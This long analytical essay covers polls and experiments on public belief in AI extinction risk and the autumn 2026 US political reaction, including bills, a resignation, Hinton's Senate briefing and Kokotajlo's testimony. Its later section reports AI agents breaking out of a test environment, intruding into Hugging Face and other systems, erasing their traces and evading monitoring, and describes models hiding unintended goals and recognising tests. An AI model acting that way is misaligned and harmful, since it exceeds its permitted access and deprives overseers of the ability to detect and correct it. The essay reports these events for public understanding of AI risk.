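A person can believe that AI might cause extinction, rank it above other political issues, or be willing to do something about it. Campaigners on both sides often treat these as one thing when they talk about "getting through" to people, but each can occur without the others. Someone who puts the risk at 50% may still vote based on housing prices, and people may march against AI because it threatens their jobs without ever having heard of superintelligence.

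Belief is the easiest to study, and the most striking result comes from an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin put counter-arguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after the event. The surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times.

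The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, while 29 people raised it and 6 lowered it.

| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
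|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Inferential distance predicts this pattern. But if knowing the argument makes people worried, those who already knew it should have arrived more worried than the newcomers, and the newcomers arrived about as worried as everyone else. Self-selection may have hidden a difference, because newcomers who choose to spend an evening at a talk about human extinction are probably not typical. The experts' figures are weak evidence because they depend on two people changing their minds.

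Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of answering the same question twice in a room where the speaker, one of the two researchers, had an obvious view. They acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that there was social pressure. They also asked whether people agreed with the 2023 statement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and agreement rose from 93% to 96%. That question doesn't measure how people rank the risk against other problems, because they can agree that any number of things should be priorities.

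In October 2025 the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 aspects of AI, on a scale from 0 to 4. Half, chosen at random, read only a one-sentence definition of each aspect, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence included a version of Bostrom's paper-clip example in which a system is told to make as much money as possible. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points, which could easily be due to chance.

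This is evidence against the hope that people only need a better explanation, but the test was limited. The average covers all 16 subjects, so a change specific to superintelligence could be lost in it, and one paragraph among 16 is too brief to count as a patient explanation. Many participants were also fairly concerned already, so their concern had less room to rise.

The same participants ranked superintelligence 13th among their worries about AI. Misinformation came first, ahead of scams and authoritarian control, and jobs came fourth. The gradual surrender of decisions to AI came seventh, so people worried more about losing control when the description did not mention a superhuman machine. Relationships with AI came 15th, although Trippenbach and colleagues recommend them as one of the two best subjects for a campaign. Many of the differences in the middle of the list are too small to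 be reliable. Average concern about superintelligence was still above "somewhat concerned". Travis M. compared worries about AI only with each other, not with worries about other issues such as hospitals or rent.

Noah Wilson found a much larger effect in a pilot study that randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. But he asked people to judge how their own concern had changed, which invites them to report a change, and a fifth of the participants were his friends and relatives. Every participant read a warning, so he could compare the warnings only with each other. A story about gradually losing control did best and an explanation of why machines take goals literally did worst, but the differences could be due to chance.

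### Whether it matters that machines "think"

Critics of the warnings also object to how people talk about AI. If journalists write that a system "thinks" or "decides", readers may think it has abilities it lacks and become needlessly afraid. In 1960, Arthur Samuel made a similar complaint about Norbert Wiener's genie.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with 815 people in the United States. They gave most participants seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems, in a version that described AI in human terms or one that didn't. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about subjects such as loss of control, jobs and responsibility for harm,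 both before and after reading.

The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. This does not rule out such language having a gradual effect over years, but a scientist who says that a system "wants" something probably does not mislead an audience much at the time.

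Another 97 of the 815 participants read alarming articles, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons. There was overwhelming evidence that they came to see AI's effect on society as less positive. They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe. The results were inconclusive on whether the articles changed their beliefs about loss of control, which is central to the scientists' warning.

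Even the loss of confidence in testing is a little uncertain. Hou and colleagues compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, and asked different questions about testing before and after, always in the same order, so part of the change could come from the questions. The result about society is more reliable because they asked that question in the same form both times.

| Study | Belief in the danger | Rank of the issue | Willingness to act |
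|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Concern only, in polls | AI against other problems, in a separate survey | Stated preference between messages |
| Kestin and Soares | Estimated probability | Agreement that it should be a priority | No |
| Travis M. | Concern only | Superintelligence against other AI worries | No |
| Wilson | Self-reported change in concern | No | Support for regulation, without any action |
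| Hou and colleagues | Agreement with statements about losing control | No | No |

None of these researchers recorded whether anyone later signed a petition or wrote to a politician, so it is risky to conclude that either the Harvard result or the message test refutes the other. MIRI needs a fairly small number of legislators and advisers to believe something extraordinary, and an hour's conversation may be a good way to persuade them. Trippenbach and colleagues need many voters to pressure politicians, who could then respond without believing in superintelligence.

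An average can also obscure a message's effect on the people who matter most to a campaign. A message that moves only one person in 100, but gets her to write to her MP every month, would score badly in a survey of a thousand people even though it led to regular contact with MPs.

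## What polls show about public awareness

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that voters will push politicians to act on AI. To do that, voters would have to know about the danger and care enough to mention it. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and human extinction since 2023, and the answers suggest that most know about the danger. Far fewer give it much *salience*, or importance relative to other issues.

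The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI as an important issue.

Of all voters, 27% expected AI to wipe out humanity, and 25% expected this but did not put AI in their top two issues. The remaining 2% did put it there, and they make up about 7% of those who expected extinction. In total, 6% of voters put AI in their top two. The other 4 points came from the 73% who didn't think extinction likely, or about 5% of that group. People who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to call AI a top issue.

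That comparison is uncertain, because Jain gives only whole percentages and 2% of the sample is about 60 people. With rounding alone, the overlap could be from 1% to 3% of voters. Believers could be three times as likely as other voters to rank AI highly, or only half as likely. But even if the overlap were 3%, about nine in ten believers left AI out of their top two.

A voter who ranks AI third counts the same as one who never thinks about it. Voters who did name AI may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills.

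### Different questions since 2023

Changes in wording make it hard to identify a trend in the polls since 2023. In spring 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were, while Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked 4,415 adults what they believed, according to Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023). Respondents agreed that AI *could* threaten civilisation, but Reuters left out the "could" in its headline, *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

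Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) covers a later question about control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) measured concern without naming any danger, so its high figure does not measure concern about extinction specifically.

Several pollsters returned to the subject after company heads gave new warnings in September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) carried a news agency's report of one poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was a new survey that reused the title of an earlier one. In the latest poll, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

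| Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 (YouGov) | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| May 2023 (Reuters) | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | 61% agreed |
| August 2025 (Ipsos) | Whether AI will have unpredictable consequences that people cannot ultimately control | 67% agreed |
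| Late 2025 (Yahoo/YouGov) | Whether AI will destroy humanity someday | 53% said likely |
| March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | "How concerned are you about AI" | 80% very or somewhat concerned |
| May to June 2026 (Jain) | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% said likely |
| September 2026 (The Express Tribune) | Risk that AI destroys humanity | About two thirds said at least moderate |
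| September 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| October 2026 (The Pulse of NH) | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% said high |

Polls on AI risk are hard to compare because being concerned that something could happen is a much weaker claim than calling the risk high. The polls therefore don't show that concern rose by more than half between April 2023 (46%) and September 2026 (73%), or that it nearly halved between May 2023 (61%) and October 2026 (33%). Landymore (2026) makes a similar mistake in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, which infers terror from a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity, although people can believe that without being terrified.

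Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, so the answers can be compared fairly. The share who said more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, and was 53% in September. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the last two polls, but public pessimism about AI's effect on daily life did not increase.

### What the wording changes

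In YouGov's first poll, in April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were concerned that AI could end the human race. Earlier questions in the poll had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether people supported a pause in AI development, and had mentioned fears of "profound risks". Critics suspected that these questions had frightened people into saying they were concerned. YouGov then polled another 1,000 people with the frightening material removed or moved to the end. This poll first asked about extinction from any cause, then listed AI alongside eight other causes and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46% said they were concerned about AI.

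The critics were therefore wrong about the order of the questions, but the second poll gave other grounds for caution. Respondents were inconsistent, with 66% concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons but only 43% concerned about human extinction in general. AI experts made the same mistake when AI Impacts surveyed them. A quarter of the poll's respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes of concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, but ahead of asteroids and aliens.

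Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, repeated much of this work later that April with 2,444 adults and added deadlines. It estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. In the YouGov poll, which set no deadline, 44% called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely. The polls also used different answer scales, so the deadlines may not explain the whole gap. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. It also found that 72% said that in their daily lives they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

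In June 2023, a second survey by Rethink Priorities (2023) asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common was about 1%. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures as Americans' estimate of the risk. In the same survey, 59% of respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction.

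Rethink Priorities also looked for signs that people hide their fears out of embarrassment. Someone who won't admit to a belief may still report honestly what they think others believe. In April, respondents guessed on average that 18% of Americans thought extinction within 10 years at least moderately likely, twice the share who said so themselves. The group notes that respondents may have overestimated how many others were worried. The result is weak evidence that fear of ridicule keeps people quiet, but it is one of the few attempts to measure this.

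### What people expect AI to do

These polls show that people know the conclusion of the scientists' argument, but they provide less evidence about whether people know the reasons. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents harming it. That may be a considered judgment, since many specialists also regard misuse as the nearer danger. But some people, like earlier audiences, may not know how a machine could get the wrong goal.

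The best evidence on that missing step comes from a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while a quarter took neither side. The statement is a little ambiguous, because a chatbot does usually wait for instructions. Still, only a third rejected this view, which Arthur Samuel would have recognised and which the scientists think is mistaken.

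People who say they know more about AI are also more worried, as inferential distance predicts. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and using AI a lot is not the same as understanding the argument. In 2023, frequent users were much more worried about extinction than people who never used AI. Yet in Chapman University's April 2026 survey of American fears, weekly users were less afraid than non-users that AI would harm politics (46% compared with 55%), according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*.

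### Polls by campaigners

Campaigners often cite polls to lawmakers, and some commission their own. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) appeared in the same month as the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. In the survey of 2,000 adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable, and 73% supported strong regulation.

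The institute gave participants short definitions before asking about both benefits and risks. Definitions are reasonable for an unfamiliar subject, but the results therefore describe people who had just read the institute's account of superhuman AI.

Independent polls agree with the institute's findings more closely on regulation than on stopping AI development. In September 2026, 86% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. When the same poll offered four options, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The institute's finding that 64% favour an "immediate pause" may therefore include many people who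 would accept a slowdown if given that option. The institute also cites a less favourable result from YouGov, which found in March 2025 that 37% were concerned about AI ending the human race. If the question was the same as in 2023, concern had fallen by nine points.

### Why worried people vote on other things

Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little idea of how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that only a crisis would change how much AI matters to voters.

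Other surveys also suggest that people see AI as a bigger risk to others than to themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% of adults considered AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% considered it that risky for themselves. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own. The answers about jobs are consistent, because most workers can keep their jobs in a shrinking labour market. Extinction would kill everyone, so it would have to seem remote in time for people to feel safe from it. It may well seem remote, because the median respondent's 15% chance of extinction by 2100 comes to about 1 in 500 a year if spread evenly. Scientists would reply that the risk isn't spread evenly and depends on when somebody builds a superintelligence.

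People may also feel powerless. In October 2026, 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, according to The Pulse of NH, and in September 74% had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. Someone who expects both parties to fail has no reason to choose between them on this issue. But distrust is only indirect evidence that people feel powerless, since many people who distrust politicians still vote.

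Rethink Priorities raised the possibility that many answers are "pseudo-opinions" that people make up when a pollster calls. Some answers do seem to be made up, since a quarter of respondents worried about alien invasion. The Argument's result also suggests this, because a belief invented on the spot would not affect how someone ranks AI.

Voters may instead be putting more immediate problems first. Before the November midterm elections, American voters were dealing with 3.7% inflation and a war with Iran. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI as concerns. Even among worries about AI, some are more immediate than extinction. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported in June that 53% of Americans feared AI would cost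 them or someone in their household a job.

This last explanation accounts well for AI's low rank overall, but less well for why believers and non-believers ranked it so similarly. Someone who weighs problems carefully should give more weight to one they believe will probably kill everyone. The similarity makes more sense if believers answered without much thought, expected the danger to be far off, or felt helpless.

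Pollsters could separate these explanations fairly cheaply. They could interview the same people again a month later, since shallow answers would often change. They could ask believers when they expect the catastrophe. If remoteness is the obstacle, those who say "within ten years" should rank AI much higher than those who say "within a century". They could also tell a random half of the believers about a treaty or a candidate with a plausible plan. If people had felt powerless, that half should rank AI higher than the other half does. If voters are weighing one problem against another, AI should rise in the ranking when prices fall or the war ends.

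The midterms at least show that AI can matter to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in exit polls that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports a September Emerson poll in which AI regulation came just after immigration and petrol prices. It also cites a Pew survey that asked people to name issues in their own words. Government ethics came second to the economy in that survey, with only 9%. The Argument's 6% for AI is less dismal by that standard, although the questions differed.

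Data centres fit Jain's explanation best, because people can see them from the road. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked opponents in March why they didn't want one nearby, it listed electricity costs, water use and noise as possible reasons, and most chose the first two. A candidate could satisfy these voters by promising to block a data centre, without mentioning superintelligence.

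## The alarm in Washington in autumn 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of their hacking ability, some of the company's AI agents broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models and code. The agents also tried to erase their traces, according to NDTV Profit (2026). For 75 years, people who warned about superhuman AI had no accident like this to cite.

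Other companies had similar incidents. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems during tests, and one in which a Meta model hacked another company. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* adds that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki for two months. No monitoring system caught the agents, and two outside researchers discovered the hijacking by searching the internet.

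Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked about automated AI research in 2025, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office explains in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) that the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the technical means to stop those systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a dangerous system, and ignoring a shutdown order could cost the company $20 million a day.

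Norbert Wiener objected long ago to relying on off switches because people might not know when to use them. Lieu and Moran's bill would partly address this by requiring companies to report certain incidents and preserve the records. But a company can report only what it notices, and nobody's monitoring had detected the agents on the German wiki.

### A resignation and an essay

AI employees wrote their own letter on 28 July, but the alarm in Congress began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on social media that he was quitting. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave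 up his shares in the company.

Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher who was still at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. His colleague Samuel Marks thought it could happen in the next few years.

By 11 September dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. Amodei thought AI agents acting together might seize "the entire internet" within a year,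 perhaps within six months, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. When markets opened the following Monday, shares in AI-related companies fell around the world.

### Why politicians reacted in September

Politicians had now seen an accident and heard from an insider who suffered consequences for speaking out, and an election was no more than eight weeks away. Each of these could explain why they reacted much more strongly than before.

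The accident led quickly to one bill, but dozens of members spoke up only after Coxon's post, about seven weeks later. The summer recess explains some of the delay but not all of it, because the House was still in recess when Coxon resigned, and members reacted online without waiting to return.

Insiders had quit before. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later left OpenAI, partly to speak more freely. Neither departure drew a comparable reaction in Congress. Coxon was much less famous than Hinton but had the advantage of speaking after the break-in, when fewer people needed convincing that AI agents could do serious things nobody had asked for.

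Giving up his shares also protected Coxon from the suspicion that he was advertising. Hubinger and Marks were open to that suspicion because Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public, though companies don't usually tell investors that their product may kill them. OpenAI was easier to suspect. It asked Congress that week for mandatory national safety rules, but built them around requirements it said it already met, while a political fund financed by OpenAI's president was spending money against state regulation.

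The 2028 presidential election mattered too. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes potential candidates rushing to release AI proposals in September. But John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, had already said in July that a bill he was writing would address "catastrophic risks" from AI, so Coxon did not prompt that bill.

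These causes came so close together that nobody can measure their effects separately. The order of events suggests that the break-in made members more willing to believe a warning, and that Coxon and Hubinger then gave them one short enough to repeat.

Coxon's sentence was short because it left out the argument. He reported what AI developers believe, much as ControlAI's adviser opens her briefings with a list of famous signatories. A member of Congress could repeat the sentence accurately without knowing why an AI system would kill anyone. It gives people who distrust the developers' judgment no reason to change their minds, and at least one senior Democrat was not persuaded. "I think he's wrong," this lawmaker told Solender on condition of anonymity, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

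The same lawmaker, the top Democrat on a House or Senate committee, supported a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn a great deal about the subject when the committee could "do that work for me". Unlike Jack Clark's imaginary policymaker, who had no staff to spare for checking the warning, this lawmaker had staff but preferred to use them for something else. That is a defensible choice, but it means the lawmaker judged Coxon wrong before anyone in the office had looked into it closely.

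### An hour with Geoffrey Hinton

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, invited his colleagues to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the break-in. None of the speakers came from the AI companies. At the Senate's 2023 forums on AI, by contrast, company executives had explained what rules they could accept.

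Senators and House members attended, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican senator there, according to an NBC News report relayed by HuffPost Greece (2026). Nobody testified under oath or kept a public record, so outsiders know only what participants told reporters afterwards.

Hinton told the reporters that forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive had fallen from 30 or 50 years, to 10 or 20, to "only a few years". Asked how long Congress had to act, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He also said that AI was now designing better AI, called this recursive self-improvement, and warned that it would get out of control unless people slowed it down.

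Hinton's explanation is easy to follow, and politicians understand deadlines. But he went straight from self-improvement to loss of control, as the Obama White House had in 2016, without explaining why a better AI would do something its makers did not want. He also went beyond the published evidence, since OpenAI maintained that humans were still central to its research. If September 2027 passes without a disaster, many listeners will remember his deadline without the "maybe" he attached to it.

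He called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl". This explanation has an advantage over Wiener's genie, because nobody thinks the Chernobyl reactor was evil or had a will. It suggests that small accidents precede big ones and that someone should act on the small one. But it could also lead listeners to favour a milder remedy than Hinton's. Engineers worked out what had gone wrong at Chernobyl and kept running reactors under stricter rules, whereas Hinton was asking companies to slow down because they do not know how to make the technology safe.

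In May 2023, Senator Kennedy asked Altman about a "berserk wing" of the AI community that might use the technology to kill everyone. After Hinton's briefing, he described a different danger, that AI might stop being a tool under human control and become an independent species through recursive self-improvement. This account is second-hand and was translated through Greek. If it is accurate, a conservative senator had learned to state the scientists' warning, but not yet to explain why the new species would want anything harmful.

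A few hours after the briefing, the Senate considered a request to pass the AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The act would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into advanced models. (HuffPost Greece attributes the request to Hinton, but only a senator can make one.) A single objection blocks such a request, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He argued that acting before people understood the technology could kill innovation and set the country back decades. His argument is one side of Yoshua Bengio's "evidence dilemma", and he could hold it even if he understood everything Hinton said.

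### Humans as the board of directors

On 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. He had five minutes, about as long as Stuart Russell had in 2023, and he published the text as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). It covers more of the argument than anyone else had managed in five minutes.

Kokotajlo started with the companies' stated goal, which is to build AI systems that are better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. They plan to get there by automating AI research. AI already writes almost all the code at these companies, and Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance that it would be doing the whole research process by the end of 2028.

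Then he described what that would be like for the people in charge. About a thousand agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a company that automated its research would have groups of hundreds of thousands. People today are like managers with AI employees, but in the automated company they would be like "the board of directors to a company composed entirely of AIs", relying on explanations written by AI while everything happened faster and faster.

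The comparison works because senators have seen boards fail. A board has full legal authority, but it meets only occasionally and gets most of its information from the managers. Kokotajlo could therefore explain how people could lose control of AI without it rebelling, and he didn't have to mention consciousness or robots. Wiener had made the same point in 1959 with the example of a driver who reacts only after hitting the wall. Kokotajlo's version adds that the people in charge depend on the AI for their information.

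The comparison could also wrongly reassure people like the British parliamentarian who trusted company boards to stop unacceptable risks. Real directors can hire outside auditors, listen to a whistleblower or dismiss the chief executive. The comparison frightens only people who notice that Kokotajlo's company has no human employees to blow the whistle and that its auditors may also depend on AI.

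He then had to show that the AI employees might not do what the board wanted. He said that today's systems sometimes pursue goals other than the ones they were given, and sometimes hide it. His example was the Hugging Face agents, which knew they were going beyond their task and did it anyway. The accident let him skip the hardest step of the argument, explaining how training gives a system unintended goals, and point to something that had happened. The example is quick to give and hard to laugh at, but it is less general than the explanation. A sceptic can answer that OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so it is no surprise that the agents hacked. And a listener who doesn't know how goals go wrong in training can't easily judge whether the next generation of systems will be better or worse.

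Kokotajlo anticipated part of that reply. The agents had received some safety training and scored reasonably well on tests of their behavior, so the tests had missed the problem. He gave three reasons to expect such problems to become harder to detect: AI systems increasingly recognize when they are being tested, researchers are losing the ability to follow a system's reasoning by reading what it writes to itself, and systems that are superhuman at hacking could falsify the records. He quoted OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who predicted that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not".

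This implies that good behaviour is no longer reassuring. Kokotajlo is right that a test is worth little if the system recognises it as a test. But someone who accepts his reasoning still needs to know what would count as evidence of safety, and he did not have time to explain that.

He wanted far more openness, and complained that OpenAI had given METR, the nonprofit that investigated the break-in, only six days on its premises and access to one incident out of several. He compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one worker's death but not being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also wanted companies to devote less of their computing power to AI research, perhaps 10% instead of about half, and to use the rest for customers and safety work. He said lawmakers could check whether the companies had slowed down by looking at measured progress towards automated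 research, which would slow too.

In those five minutes, Kokotajlo gave Congress most of the argument but never mentioned its conclusion, extinction. Coxon agrees with him about the danger, but told Congress that conclusion without explaining the reasoning behind it.

It is less clear whether the senators followed him. A viewer of the two-hour session commented under the text that Hawley emphasized making AI companies legally liable for harm, the remedy he preferred in May 2023. Liability works well for injured customers but badly for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue, so he may have kept this preference from a time when he was worried about other things. He may equally have chosen it as the measure most likely to win Republican votes.

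### China, haste and doubt

President Trump had heard the conclusion and rejected it. On 10 September he said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and worried instead about what would happen "if we don't win AI". Three days later Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI. He wanted members to meet with the heads of the AI companies first.

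Johnson was making two arguments. The one about China has the same weakness it had in the 2025 hearings, which is that winning the race doesn't protect the winner if it can't control the AI it builds. That argument had also become harder to make on the companies' behalf, since Amodei, Altman and Musk were now asking for a slower pace.

His argument about haste is better, and a bill from Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, helps support it. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could spend 20 years in prison. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and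 carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. The summary's looser wording could arguably cover systems already on sale. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists the ability to speed up AI research among the bill's criteria, and companies say their current models do that.

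The bill would also start the pause in America before any other country had agreed to one, although it tells the government to seek international agreements. So a member of Congress could believe everything Kokotajlo said and still vote against the bill.

Sources disagree even on the date of the bill. MeriTalk reports that Sanders introduced it on 3 September, but CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that he and Casar were only planning to at that point, and on 11 September Solender quoted Sanders saying they would do so soon. The Los Angeles Times and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both date the proposal to 23 September, which is probably right.

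The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He also announced that American government documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concludes that he did not know the word already had a meaning. Common Dreams is a progressive site critical of Trump, but his own explanation supports that conclusion. If he meant AI in general, he was promising to encourage an industry, and had neither accepted nor rejected what the scientists say about machines that outperform everyone. The change still made the scientists' work harder, because the American government was now using their most precise term for any chatbot. Ray Kurzweil's followers had already spoiled "Singularity" for them, and Kamala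 Harris had stretched the meaning of "existential".

On 23 September, while Sanders and Casar were presenting their ban, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. The headline of *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) covers both events and describes company heads urging the UN to act. By then, the company heads' views were closer to the scientists' than to those of their own president.

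Some specialists thought the alarm went beyond the evidence. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West of Brookings expected AI to take years, if not decades, to match the full range of human abilities. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. If they are right, a one-year deadline makes little sense, and Congress could take longer to act.

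But the right policy does not depend only on the date. Marcus is very sceptical of the technology, yet in 2023 he supported a pause and a licensing agency. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need general intelligence to do so.

Politicians who tried to follow the argument about timing heard a confusing set of numbers that autumn.

| Speaker | What the date refers to | When |
|---|---|---|
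| Amodei | A group of AI agents takes control of the internet | Possibly within 6 to 12 months |
| Hinton | Time left for Congress to act | "Maybe a year" |
| Kokotajlo | Companies automate the whole of AI research | About a 50% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Coxon | AI kills everyone, as its developers think it could | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than a 10% chance within ten years |
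| West | AI matches human skills comprehensively | Years, if not decades |

Only West disagrees with the others. The remaining five are predicting when different events will happen, so they could all be right. But a busy senator who remembers only "a year", "2028" and "ten years" may reasonably conclude that the experts are guessing.

### The bill that was supposed to pass

The bill Thune had mentioned in July had the best chance. He was writing it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, who had chaired the 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race". People involved told Gold on 10 September that no other AI safety bill could succeed before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

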